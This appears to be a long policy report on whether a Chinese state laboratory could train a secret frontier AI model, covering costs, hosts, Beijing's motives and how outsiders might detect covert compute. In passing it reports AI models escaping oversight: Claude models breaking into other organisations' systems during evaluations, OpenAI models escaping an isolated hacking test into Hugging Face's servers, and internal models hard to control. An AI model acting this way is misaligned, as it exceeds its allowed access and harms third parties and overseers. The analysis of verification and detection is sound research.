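*首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026) describes a draft regulation in Hangzhou, Zhejiang Lab's home city, with a separate chapter on open source. The chapter covers how to evaluate people who work on open-source projects and how to reward the practical use of their results. If the city adopts the regulation, researchers there will have one more reason to publish. But the draft only encourages open work, and Zhejiang Lab answers mainly to the province.

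A laboratory can keep some of its work secret and still receive state recognition for it, because China's national science awards include defence and security projects that do not appear on the public lists.

### Open and confidential work side by side

One institution can do both classified and open work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses its El Capitan supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work and Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design, for open research. The laboratory can apply the same engineering knowledge to both machines while keeping their data separate.

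An AI laboratory could divide its work in a similar way. It would train and publish an ordinary model, then copy the parameters to an isolated cluster. A smaller team would continue training the copy there on restricted data and transfer nothing back, so the public version would contain no trace of the private one.

The isolated cluster can be small if the task is narrow. Repeating the training of Shanghai's larger Mobius model, which took about 1.8×10^22 operations, would take 64 H800 cards about 13 days at 25% utilisation. A cluster this small could not handle a training run from scratch at the lower bar.

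Under China's state secrets law, the staff responsible for a project propose one of three secrecy levels, and an official with classification authority decides. The laboratory then needs suitable clearance for the people, rooms and computers involved.

### What a 90-day run costs

The price of Cloud Brain III is uncertain, but a similar machine would cost an estimated $340 million, assuming 12,500 Ascend 910C cards for the first 10 EFLOPS. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Huawei charged about $8.2 million for a supernode of 384 of these chips, so the 33 supernodes needed would cost about $270 million. The other $70 million assumes that storage, buildings and cooling add a quarter to that cost.

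If the machine is useful for four years, a 90-day run uses up about 6% of its life:

$340 million × 90 ÷ 1,461 ≈ $21 million.

A supernode of this type draws roughly 560 kilowatts, or about 1.46 kilowatts per card. The whole cluster would need about 18 megawatts, or 23 with cooling, and would use about 49 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. At an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 29 million yuan, or $4 million.

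| Item | 90 days | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hardware and buildings | $21 million | $85 million |
| Electricity | $4 million | $17 million |
| 150 staff at 2 million yuan a year | $10 million | $42 million |
| Total | $35 million | about $144 million |

The hardware share is the least certain figure. It would be $17 million if the machine lasted five years and $28 million if it lasted three. As a rough check, renting about 10,000 H800s for 90 days would cost $33 million to $66 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume. Those prices include electricity and the owner's profit, so a somewhat higher figure makes sense.

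The same method gives about $50 million for 90 days on the completed 16-EFLOPS machine. The full-year figure is more realistic for a serious programme, because a team needs time for experiments before the final run.

Reliable current budgets for the four hosts are scarce, so this comparison uses their funders' budgets and their competitors' spending. A year on the 10-EFLOPS machine would cost about as much as MiniMax spent on research computing in roughly a year, and two thirds of what Z.ai spent. China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan ($56 billion) for science and technology in 2025, and 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) for defence. The programme would cost about 0.26% of the science and technology budget or 0.06% of the defence budget.

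The burden would differ from host to host:

| Host | What it would still have to pay for |
|---|---|
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | mainly electricity and staff, since the state has already paid for much of the machine |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | a rented or borrowed cluster, unless it has newer machines that it has not described |
| Zhejiang Lab | a cluster and most of the core team |
| NUDT | a cluster or time at a civilian centre, plus extra staff |

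For Peng Cheng, the largest burden would be the three months of computing time lost to other users, rather than any new spending. The other hosts would need either about $340 million for a machine or someone willing to lend them one. A city or province could afford the machine, but its officials would probably want a visible result in return.

The state also has a 60 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) AI investment fund, according to a Caixin headline. It would be an odd source of money for a secret model, since investment funds normally back businesses that might earn a return.

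### What a developer without customers lacks

The most obvious loss is revenue. A company can use income from one model to train the next, while a laboratory with no sales has to ask its funder for more money. A single run is easy to finance this way, but a programme that costs $144 million a year and produces nothing visible would need a funder willing to keep supporting it.

User feedback is harder to replace with money. When people choose the better of two answers, rewrite a request or give up, they show the developer where the model fails, and the developer can train on those signals. A public service also brings in requests that its engineers would not have thought of.

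Internal users can supply some of this feedback, and theirs may be better than the public's on specialised work, because an engineer or intelligence analyst knows when an answer is wrong. But a small group takes longer to run into rare failures. The table compares an assumed 1,000 internal users, each having 20 conversations a day, with a public service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

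| How often a failure occurs | Internal users | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| once in 47,000 conversations | one case every 2.4 days | about 2,100 cases a day |
| once in a million | one case every 50 days | 100 cases a day |
| once in 100 million | one case every 14 years | one case a day |

The rate in the top row is from a real example, but one involving tests rather than conversations. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. So a developer can find fairly rare failures by running many tests, without any customers.

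Such tests are cheap. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played the user in a million conversations and wrote 2,000 tokens in each. That would take about

2 × 4.9×10^10 × 2,000 × 10^6 ≈ 2×10^20 operations.

Even at 10% utilisation, the first 10 EFLOPS of Cloud Brain III could do this in just over three minutes. Artificial users tend to ask what their designers expected, so they are better for checking for known problems than for discovering new ones.

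The rarest failures matter less for a model with few users. A laboratory that has 20,000 conversations a day with its model will probably never see a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations. The risk grows if the host later gives the model to hundreds of thousands of soldiers or connects it to important systems without a public trial first.

Synthetic data can replace much of the remaining feedback in mathematics and programming, because software can check the model's answers during reinforcement learning. It works less well for advice, long reports or military planning, where software can't easily distinguish a good answer from a merely plausible one. For those tasks, the host would need expert graders with security clearances, who are expensive and busy.

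The best substitute is an open model from a company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have already learned from their users, and a host that downloads their models gets part of that benefit. It can also use the work of outside developers, who have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen worldwide, according to ifeng (凤凰网). The host doesn't have to publish its own improvements in return, but it can't ask those developers to fix the parts it keeps secret.

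If a host spent a year training a secret model from scratch, a company might also release a better one for free before the host finished. The host would then have to show that its private data or extra secrecy had been worth the money.

### The American example

A model can be useful without being released, as the leading American companies show. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that these models had been hard to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

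These models show that an institution can train, test and routinely use a model internally. They are weaker evidence that an institution could rely on such models alone. OpenAI and Anthropic fund their research partly with income from public models, and they can use what they learn from customers to improve the internal ones. They also employ many AI researchers who can use a strong model immediately. A Chinese state host would have public money instead of sales, but it would have no customers to learn from and fewer staff to test the model.

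The American models are not fully secret either. Outsiders know they exist, and the companies may later release some of them or their successors.

### Three degrees of silence

"Unreleased" can mean three things. An *unsold* model has no paying customers and no public service. An *unpublished* model also has no downloadable parameters and no technical paper. An *unknown* model is one whose existence the host has kept from the public. A laboratory could announce that it has trained a strong model and still keep it unsold and unpublished, as some companies do.

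| Host | Unsold | Unpublished | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | easy | feasible | hard for a run that uses most of Cloud Brain III |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | easy | easy for a side project, costly for a flagship | plausible for an adapted model, hard for a large run from scratch |
| Zhejiang Lab | easy | feasible | plausible for a small model, hard for a large one |
| NUDT | normal | normal for sensitive work | plausible for an adapted model, harder for a large run |

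None of the four depends on selling language models. Even so, keeping a model unreleased would slightly disadvantage Shanghai AI Laboratory, which offers its main model as an online service and would lose the feedback from it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory would lose the most by keeping its best model unpublished. Users expect a new Intern flagship about every six months, and the laboratory uses its public record to recruit. It could avoid most of the damage by publishing one model and withholding a specialised version. Zhejiang Lab has fewer releases that draw wide attention, so fewer people would notice if it withheld a model, but its scientific partners would still expect papers and working tools.

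Peng Cheng Laboratory could easily explain an unpublished model. Its new machine's official purpose includes research on very large neural networks, so the laboratory could describe a training run as an engineering test and never publish the result. Hiding the model's existence would be harder, because outside researchers, Huawei and the city all have an interest in how the machine is used.

NUDT would need the least explanation for keeping a model unreleased. Its researchers already publish some work and keep other work secret, and its funder doesn't expect its models to be downloaded. If NUDT adapted an open model on its own modest cluster, full secrecy would be close to normal practice. A run at the lower bar would probably use a civilian centre or a borrowed machine outside the university, so people without military careers would also have to keep it secret.

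## Whether Beijing would choose a state laboratory over companies

Companies train China's strongest models, so Beijing would need a particular reason to put a state laboratory in charge of one. Analysts disagree about whether general AI is already a central state project, but they mostly argue about what Beijing wants, which doesn't settle who would do the training.

### The case for a central project

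Johnson (2025), of the Jamestown Foundation, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Communist Party has made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a top-priority project. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Johnson traces the idea through eight years of official texts, from a line about general AI models in the State Council's 2017 plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Between the two plans, Xi Jinping twice addressed the Party's leaders in the Politburo about AI.

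Johnson's main institutional example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. BIGAI's task is to build agents with basic human mental abilities. This doesn't have to involve training very large language models, and Beijing's 2023 measures on AGI also mention robots and brain-inspired systems. A government could spend heavily on AGI in this sense without attempting a frontier training run.

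Most of Johnson's evidence consists of speeches, plans and local programmes. Some are modest, such as a 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia that drew just over 120 companies. Beijing's measures call for pooling computing power from several clouds, but the article gives no chip count, no budget for a central project and no example of a frontier model that BIGAI or another state body trained.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". One of Johnson's examples is a June 2025 industry ministry meeting that called for coordinating "general large models and industry-specific large models". The distinction there could be only between a chatbot and a model for steelworks.

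Johnson's account also gives companies a large role. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply breakthroughs at scale. A Politburo text that Johnson quotes in a note calls for an innovation system led by enterprises. Even if Johnson is right about Beijing's aims, a company could still be the natural host.

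Better evidence about machines has become available since the article was published. Cloud Brain III and Sugon's 100,000-card cluster both have state backing, but they serve many users, and no publicly known frontier model has been trained on either.

### The case against one

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate on the question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" and concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case. It found no centralised push and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon.

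The Skeptic's best evidence is the small budgets and data centres of state AI projects. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry funded work on general AI, the target was data centres with 1,024 GPUs. If those were H800s, one such centre could perform about 2×10^24 operations in 90 days at 25% utilisation, a fifth of the low end of the lower bar. The Bank of China promised much more, a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but that money was for everything from chips to robots and new materials.

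Parts of the debate are out of date. The Skeptic said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, but Sugon had one by July 2026. The Skeptic also pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. By October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. That would pay for about 35 machines like the first phase of Cloud Brain III, if DeepSeek could get the chips. Sugon's cluster makes a central effort more feasible, but the state has less need for one now that DeepSeek can raise this much from investors.

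In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records from China's registers of public AI services, up to November 2025, and found that private companies had dominated both the development and the deployment of models since 2023. Part of the data builds on earlier work by the research firm Trivium China. China Mobile had three models on the register, China Telecom five and the computer maker Inspur seven. Most public institutions made tools for one field, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering, but Shanghai AI Laboratory was among the minority that built general-purpose models.

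The registers provide little information about unreleased training because they cover only services for the public. Qian notes that the registers exclude military research and companies' internal systems. They also list a whole family of models as one entry, so DeepSeek and a legal chatbot from Guangxi each count once. Subsidies inflate the number of filings, since dozens of cities pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each one.

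The leading models are better evidence than the number of filings. 周力 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, singles out Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which all come from companies that publish their models' parameters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese company stalls, another can take over, and Beijing would lose that protection by relying on a single state laboratory.

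Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing controls companies more tightly when it feels technologically strong. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public and took board seats at some technology firms, but it did not move the companies' AI work into state laboratories. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, officials in Zhejiang reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly gave up their passports because they might know state secrets. Beijing has less need to replace a company with a state laboratory if it can control the company this closely.

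### The official texts of 2026

*China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of Chinese regulation up to May 2026, describes the five-year plan for 2026–2030 as aiming to build up domestic AI infrastructure and spread AI through the economy. The infrastructure could serve either a state laboratory or a company. The goal of spreading AI favours published models, because a hospital can use DeepSeek but not a model kept in a closed laboratory.

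*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay published in November in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could even threaten human survival. Its remedies include monitoring, early warning and firm red lines, along with room for industry to experiment, but it does not propose moving dangerous work into state institutions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

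Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold AI back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He did not ask for more state control, although his laboratory could gain from it. Gao sits on a national AI advisory committee, but a remark on a panel is weak evidence of government plans.

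Beijing's choice depends largely on whether it thinks a secret lead would be worth more than widespread use. A government that expected the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to settle the contest between great powers would have a strong reason to keep it in a guarded laboratory. Neither the *Qiushi* essay nor the survey's account of the five-year plan contains that idea. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the state newspaper China Daily has criticised Americans for seeing AI as a winner-take-all contest. The jacquesthibs post suggests that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If the companies came to believe in superintelligence and officials agreed, the older evidence about Beijing's priorities would be much less useful.

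### If an agreement limited commercial training

An international limit on commercial training could change the choice of host even if Beijing's beliefs stayed the same. Such a limit is not close. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Donald Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting gives little detail. In September China's foreign ministry had dismissed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for slower development as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese experts were more often sceptical of a slowdown than outright opposed to it, and some influential ones were interested in the idea.

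For a limit to move frontier training into state laboratories, five things would have to happen:

1. The agreement would have to restrict companies but exempt state research. American negotiators would have an obvious reason to refuse, and a limit on all large runs would bind Peng Cheng as much as DeepSeek.
2. The limit would have to be low enough to matter in China. The largest known Chinese runs took up to about 4×10^25 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^26 would stop American companies and leave Chinese ones alone. A ceiling of 10^25 would stop runs the size of Kimi K3's. But 90 days on the first phase of Cloud Brain III would then give a laboratory only about 2.3 times what a company could still use legally.
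3. Companies would have to give up machines. They would probably prefer to keep the cards busy with customers, experiments and smaller models. The government could rent or seize them, but those services would suffer.
4. Experienced engineers would have to follow, through secondment or new jobs. Some might welcome the chance to work on a large model again. Others could stay and improve small ones.
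5. Beijing would have to use the exemption and accept that Washington might do the same, or might abandon the agreement.

If each of the five steps had an illustrative 70% chance and they were independent, all five would happen about 17% of the time. But the steps are not independent. A government that fought hard for the exemption would probably also find the machines and the people, so the real chance depends mostly on the first step.

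If the limit covered only *commercial* training, Beijing could also bypass the laboratory by having a company do the run as a government project, using the same machines. This would require a contract and perhaps a new legal entity. Only an exemption for named institutions would clearly favour a state laboratory, and even then a company's team might do the training under the laboratory's name.

A limit would, however, give Shanghai AI Laboratory a new reason to pretrain, because companies could no longer supply it with better base models.

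### Scares, chips and an American state project

A security scare would probably bring tighter control of companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, 钟言 (2026) called on leading companies to add guardrails and rejected giving up AI development. Beijing might respond more harshly if a Chinese model damaged government networks or if someone stole a company's best model. Even then, officials could put inspectors into the company much faster than they could build a new team elsewhere.

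Tighter chip supply is a stronger argument for concentration. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. If Huawei made 300,000 AI chips a year, half its reported plan for 2026, they would fill 12 clusters of 25,000 cards, the size needed to reach the top of the lower bar, so several companies could still compete. A Grok 4-sized run would need about 325,000 cards, more than a year's output. China could then build only one such cluster, and the government would probably have to decide who got it.

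Some people in China already complain about waste. ChinaTalk's Skeptic described chips spread thinly over small clusters, many of them underused. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports worries in Chinese media and policy circles about uncoordinated deployment. Pooling chips in a state machine would answer that complaint, but an experienced company team would probably get more out of each chip than the laboratory that owns the machine.

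If the United States started a state AI project, Beijing might copy its form. 周力 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss transferring about 5% of their shares to a vehicle the government chooses. The Chinese equivalent would be a state stake in DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the American government instead trained secret models in its own laboratories, Chinese institutes would have a much stronger argument for doing the same.

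ChinaTalk mentions a Chinese precedent, the "two bombs, one satellite" programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Xi talks about this kind of mobilisation in general terms, but in early 2025 ChinaTalk found no sign that he had applied it to AGI. The comparison is loose because private Chinese companies already build AI models and scientists can download working ones for free, neither of which was true of atomic bombs. A bomb also stays useful for decades, while a company might overtake a secret AI model within a year.

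### Three ways to divide the work

Beijing could leave a run to a state laboratory, hire a company, or bring the two together on a state machine.

| Arrangement | Team | Machines | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory alone | the laboratory's own | state | few outsiders involved | little experience of large runs from scratch |
| Company under state contract | the company's | the company's or rented | an experienced team keeps its own tools | the company's other work suffers |
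| Joint team on state machines | both | state | experience and a large cluster | more people know, and control of the model may be unclear |

A laboratory working alone makes the most sense for a modest job that would not disturb anyone else, such as continued pretraining of an open model on restricted data.

For a run from scratch, a company under contract would need the fewest changes. But money would hardly persuade the richest companies. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs at most about $34 million, or 0.3% of the $12 billion that DeepSeek was raising. An official order or access to scarce chips would be more effective.

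A company could also do public and secret work side by side. In its report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that releasing open models is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. A separate annex covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The committee wants American countermeasures, so its reading of Beijing's motives calls for some caution. If the committee is right, Beijing has a reason to keep companies publishing and to order private versions separately.

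A joint team of Peng Cheng and company staff has the clearest precedents, in the laboratory's Cloud Brain projects with Huawei and Baidu. The laboratory would formally be the host because the run would use its machines, even if a company supplied most of the expertise. This is the most likely way for Peng Cheng to host a run at the lower bar.

The main positions in the dispute favour different arrangements:

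| Position | Main evidence | Arrangement it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson: AGI is a central state project | speeches, plans and local programmes | joint team on state machines |
| ChinaTalk: there is no central push | policy statements, money and machines up to early 2025 | company under contract, if Beijing wants a secret model at all |
| Qian: private companies lead | filings for public services | company under contract |
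| Singer and Sheehan: control rises and falls | regulation and the treatment of companies | company under contract, with closer supervision |

None of these positions makes it likely that a state laboratory would train a frontier model from scratch on its own. For that to happen, Beijing would have to distrust its companies so much that it preferred a less experienced team, perhaps after a serious leak.

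## What outsiders could observe

Outsiders have been fairly good at finding China's largest computers, though often months late. Working out what a computer is being used to train is much harder, and it matters more here because the machines most likely to host a large run, such as Cloud Brain III, are already publicly known.

### The exascale machines of 2021

In 2021 China reportedly had two exascale supercomputers, the new Sunway machine, OceanLight, in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. No other country had announced one, yet neither appeared in the TOP500.

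According to The Next Platform, both machines ran the TOP500's benchmark in March 2021. The site first heard about the runs in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad. It did not have enough detail to publish until late October.

Research papers supplied firmer evidence. Users had entered work for the Gordon Bell Prize, including the quantum-circuit simulation that Zhejiang Lab took part in, which showed that at least the Sunway machine was running real programs. DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reports that David Kahaner, who heads a group that follows Asian technology, gave more details at a conference that autumn.

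The first full report appeared about seven months after the benchmark runs, even though outsiders had help from a disgruntled insider and from scientists who wanted a prize. A 90-day training run that began in March would have ended about four months before the report appeared.

Some basic facts stayed uncertain for years. Both machines reportedly reached 1.05 exaflops on the benchmark, but their operators never submitted the results, as the benchmark's creator, Dongarra, confirmed in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* doubts the figure because OceanLight reached only 1.2 exaflops in the quantum simulation, which used less demanding 32-bit numbers. That result is odd but doesn't disprove the figure, since programs differ in how well they use a machine.

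Even the location of Tianhe-3 was unclear. DatacenterDynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* places it at NUDT and lists its power consumption as unknown. China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers was no more informative. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* reports a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops, less than the two missing machines were supposed to reach together.

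Nobody outside China has established the reason for the silence. The Next Platform's sources suspected politics, and some thought China didn't want to take first place only to lose it to an American machine a few months later. Neither explanation involves a secret project on the machines.

LineShine's operators, by contrast, entered it in the TOP500 in June 2026, and within days Dongarra could report its node count, memory, network and power draw. But outsiders learned only about the hardware and the projects that the operators chose to present.

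### Satellite images and heat

Satellite images can reveal a data centre mainly through its power and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what analysts can recognise at 50-centimetre resolution: large flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. Images can also correct official claims. At the study's two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, visible progress did not match company announcements.

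Overhead images don't show the chips inside a data centre. The federation's report cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts can hardly determine the chips' number, type or power use from such images. Infrared images can show waste heat, but a busy data centre gives off heat whether or not it is training AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which have the computing power of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A 10-megawatt facility needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with the computing power of 1,000 H100s is harder to identify because its cooling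 equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open-source study. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better because they have sharper images and other sources.

Analysts also need to know roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding a site's city or county in documents, then searching images of that area. Chinese documents are harder to get, and Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's data are in China. However, Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of Chinese AI data centres, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page listed a separate report on Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

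Among the four hosts, satellite imagery would help most with NUDT, because collecting it requires no permission and a large new cooling plant on a military campus would stand out. Imagery would add little if NUDT used computing time on an existing civilian machine.

### How much power Cloud Brain III needs

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the supernode behind the earlier cost estimate, performs about 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit and draws about 560 kilowatts. A cluster of 16 EFLOPS, the planned size of Cloud Brain III, would need

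16,000 PFLOPS ÷ 300 PFLOPS ≈ 53 supernodes,

53 × 0.56 megawatts ≈ 30 megawatts.

Cooling might add a quarter, for a total of about 37 megawatts. Over 90 days the cluster would use about 80 million kilowatt-hours.

At 37 megawatts, Cloud Brain III is large for a data centre but not remarkable in China. Chinese planners classify a data centre as very large if it has at least 10,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 25 megawatts in total. China had more than 10 million such racks in use by mid-2025, so Cloud Brain III would account for about 0.1% of them. It would account for about 0.003% of China's average grid load, based on Epoch AI's (2025) estimate that 30 gigawatts is about 2.5% of that load.

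In the table, the figures for American sites cover the whole site, and the others leave out cooling.

| Facility | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 EFLOPS, the smallest cluster at the lower bar, with Ascend 910Cs | about 9 megawatts |
| Large Chinese data centre (3,000 to 10,000 standard racks) | 7.5 to 25 megawatts |
| Cloud Brain III when complete, if built from Ascend 910Cs | about 30 megawatts |
| LineShine | 42 megawatts |
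| Usual starting point for a "hyperscale" site in the US | 50 to 100 megawatts |
| Ascend cluster able to match Grok 4 in 90 days (260 EFLOPS) | about 490 megawatts |
| Largest US AI sites in 2026 | about 1,000 megawatts |

Clusters at the lower bar therefore fall on both sides of the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A 5-EFLOPS cluster uses slightly less than 10 megawatts, while one the size of Cloud Brain III uses three times as much. A secret cluster at the upper bar would need about half as much power as the largest American sites and would be far harder to hide.

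The limit also changes as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If Chinese chips improved that fast, a 16-EFLOPS cluster built three years from now would need only about 7 megawatts.

Electricity records could reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same pattern. Foreign analysts also can't normally see a Chinese utility's records. They would be most useful for detecting a new civilian cluster in Shanghai or Hangzhou, where the laboratory would probably need a new grid connection.

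### Chip shipments, procurement notices and rankings

Chip counts give a rough idea of how much hardware could be missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a specific owner. About 1.1 million of the remaining chips were in China.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The difference is enough for more than 60 clusters of 21,000 cards, the size needed for the top of the lower bar. So these totals can't rule out a secret cluster, although investigating one dealer or shipment might reveal it.

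Outsiders could learn the most from shipments if Shanghai AI Laboratory bought Nvidia chips, because those have to cross a border. Huawei's Ascend chips can go from factory to laboratory without leaving China, and analysts disagree about how many the company makes.

Procurement notices can list the buyer, the chips and sometimes the model. They are most useful for tracking civilian hosts, which normally buy large equipment through public tenders, and routine work at NUDT. They don't cover the PLA's classified purchases.

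Rankings help outsiders detect computers only when a laboratory wants attention, which in practice means Peng Cheng. Its Cloud Brain III, for example, set an IO500 storage record four months before the system's first 10 EFLOPS entered trial operation. A missing entry is no evidence that a computer doesn't exist, since the exascale machines existed without one.

### Signs of a run in progress

A large run on a shared machine leaves fewer cards for other users. If Sugon 8000's operators reserved a fifth of it for three months, users might notice longer queues or fewer large jobs. But the machine is already full, so they would probably blame ordinary demand. Queues are most useful as evidence of training by Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and NUDT, which might all have to borrow a cluster. Researchers who use Cloud Brain III through Peng Cheng's OpenI community could notice similar changes,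 once the machine has a regular schedule for comparison.

A halt in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their work had become secret. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the only one of the four that releases models regularly enough for a similar inference. A year without a release would need an explanation, though it could be an ordinary one, such as a failed run or a decision to sell the next model. If the laboratory released one model while withholding another, outsiders would see no gap.

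Staff movements would be a better signal for Zhejiang Lab and NUDT, since both would have to borrow most of their core team to train a model from scratch. Outsiders could notice if 30 experienced people disappeared from the author lists of DeepSeek's papers within a few months, but it would be harder to learn where they had gone. China's travel restrictions have also made absence from foreign conferences a weaker signal, because an engineer who stops attending may lack permission to leave the country.

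People who know about a project are probably the best source, as the tip-off in 2021 suggests. Reuters also learned of the lithography project in Shenzhen, even though some of the project's staff worked under false names. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring. It compares this with the search for secret weapons programmes and cites a 2004 British government review of such intelligence. That review also shows the risk of relying on such intelligence, since it found that much of the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons had been unreliable.

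Intelligence matters most for NUDT, where public records are thinnest. An engineer on the project would know about both the machine and the model, so one source could answer both questions. But the public may never learn the answers, and a government that announces a discovery may have its own reasons for doing so.

### Estimates of the chance of detection

Recent studies estimate how much computing power could stay hidden, but they mostly assume an international agreement that doesn't exist. There seems to be no published estimate of how likely outsiders would be to detect a secret training run by a Chinese state laboratory today.

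The most specific numbers come from Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centres. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% confidence interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both sides act competently.

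In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reader gives a median of 1.5 million. Even 200,000 is about ten times the number needed for a run at the top of the lower bar. If the same percentages applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which still includes the cluster size needed for a large Chinese run.

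These figures describe what China could hide when the agreement starts. The 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for later detection, according to a reply to the same reader. The post also reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, presents the result more optimistically. It states that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. But it applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be about 14% of China's.

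Koopmanschap and Barten reach a more cautious conclusion without giving probabilities. They expect most facilities above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be detectable if nobody deliberately hides them, but they can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. They consider tracking new chips and monitoring known sites more manageable, because inspectors can start at a small number of factories and data centres. They leave out legal and political obstacles, which may matter sooner than the technical ones.

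Friedman's main objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is political. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead and who should inspect sites linked to the military. If China refused those inspections, one of the main assumptions behind the estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% would no longer hold.

### A known machine with an unknown workload

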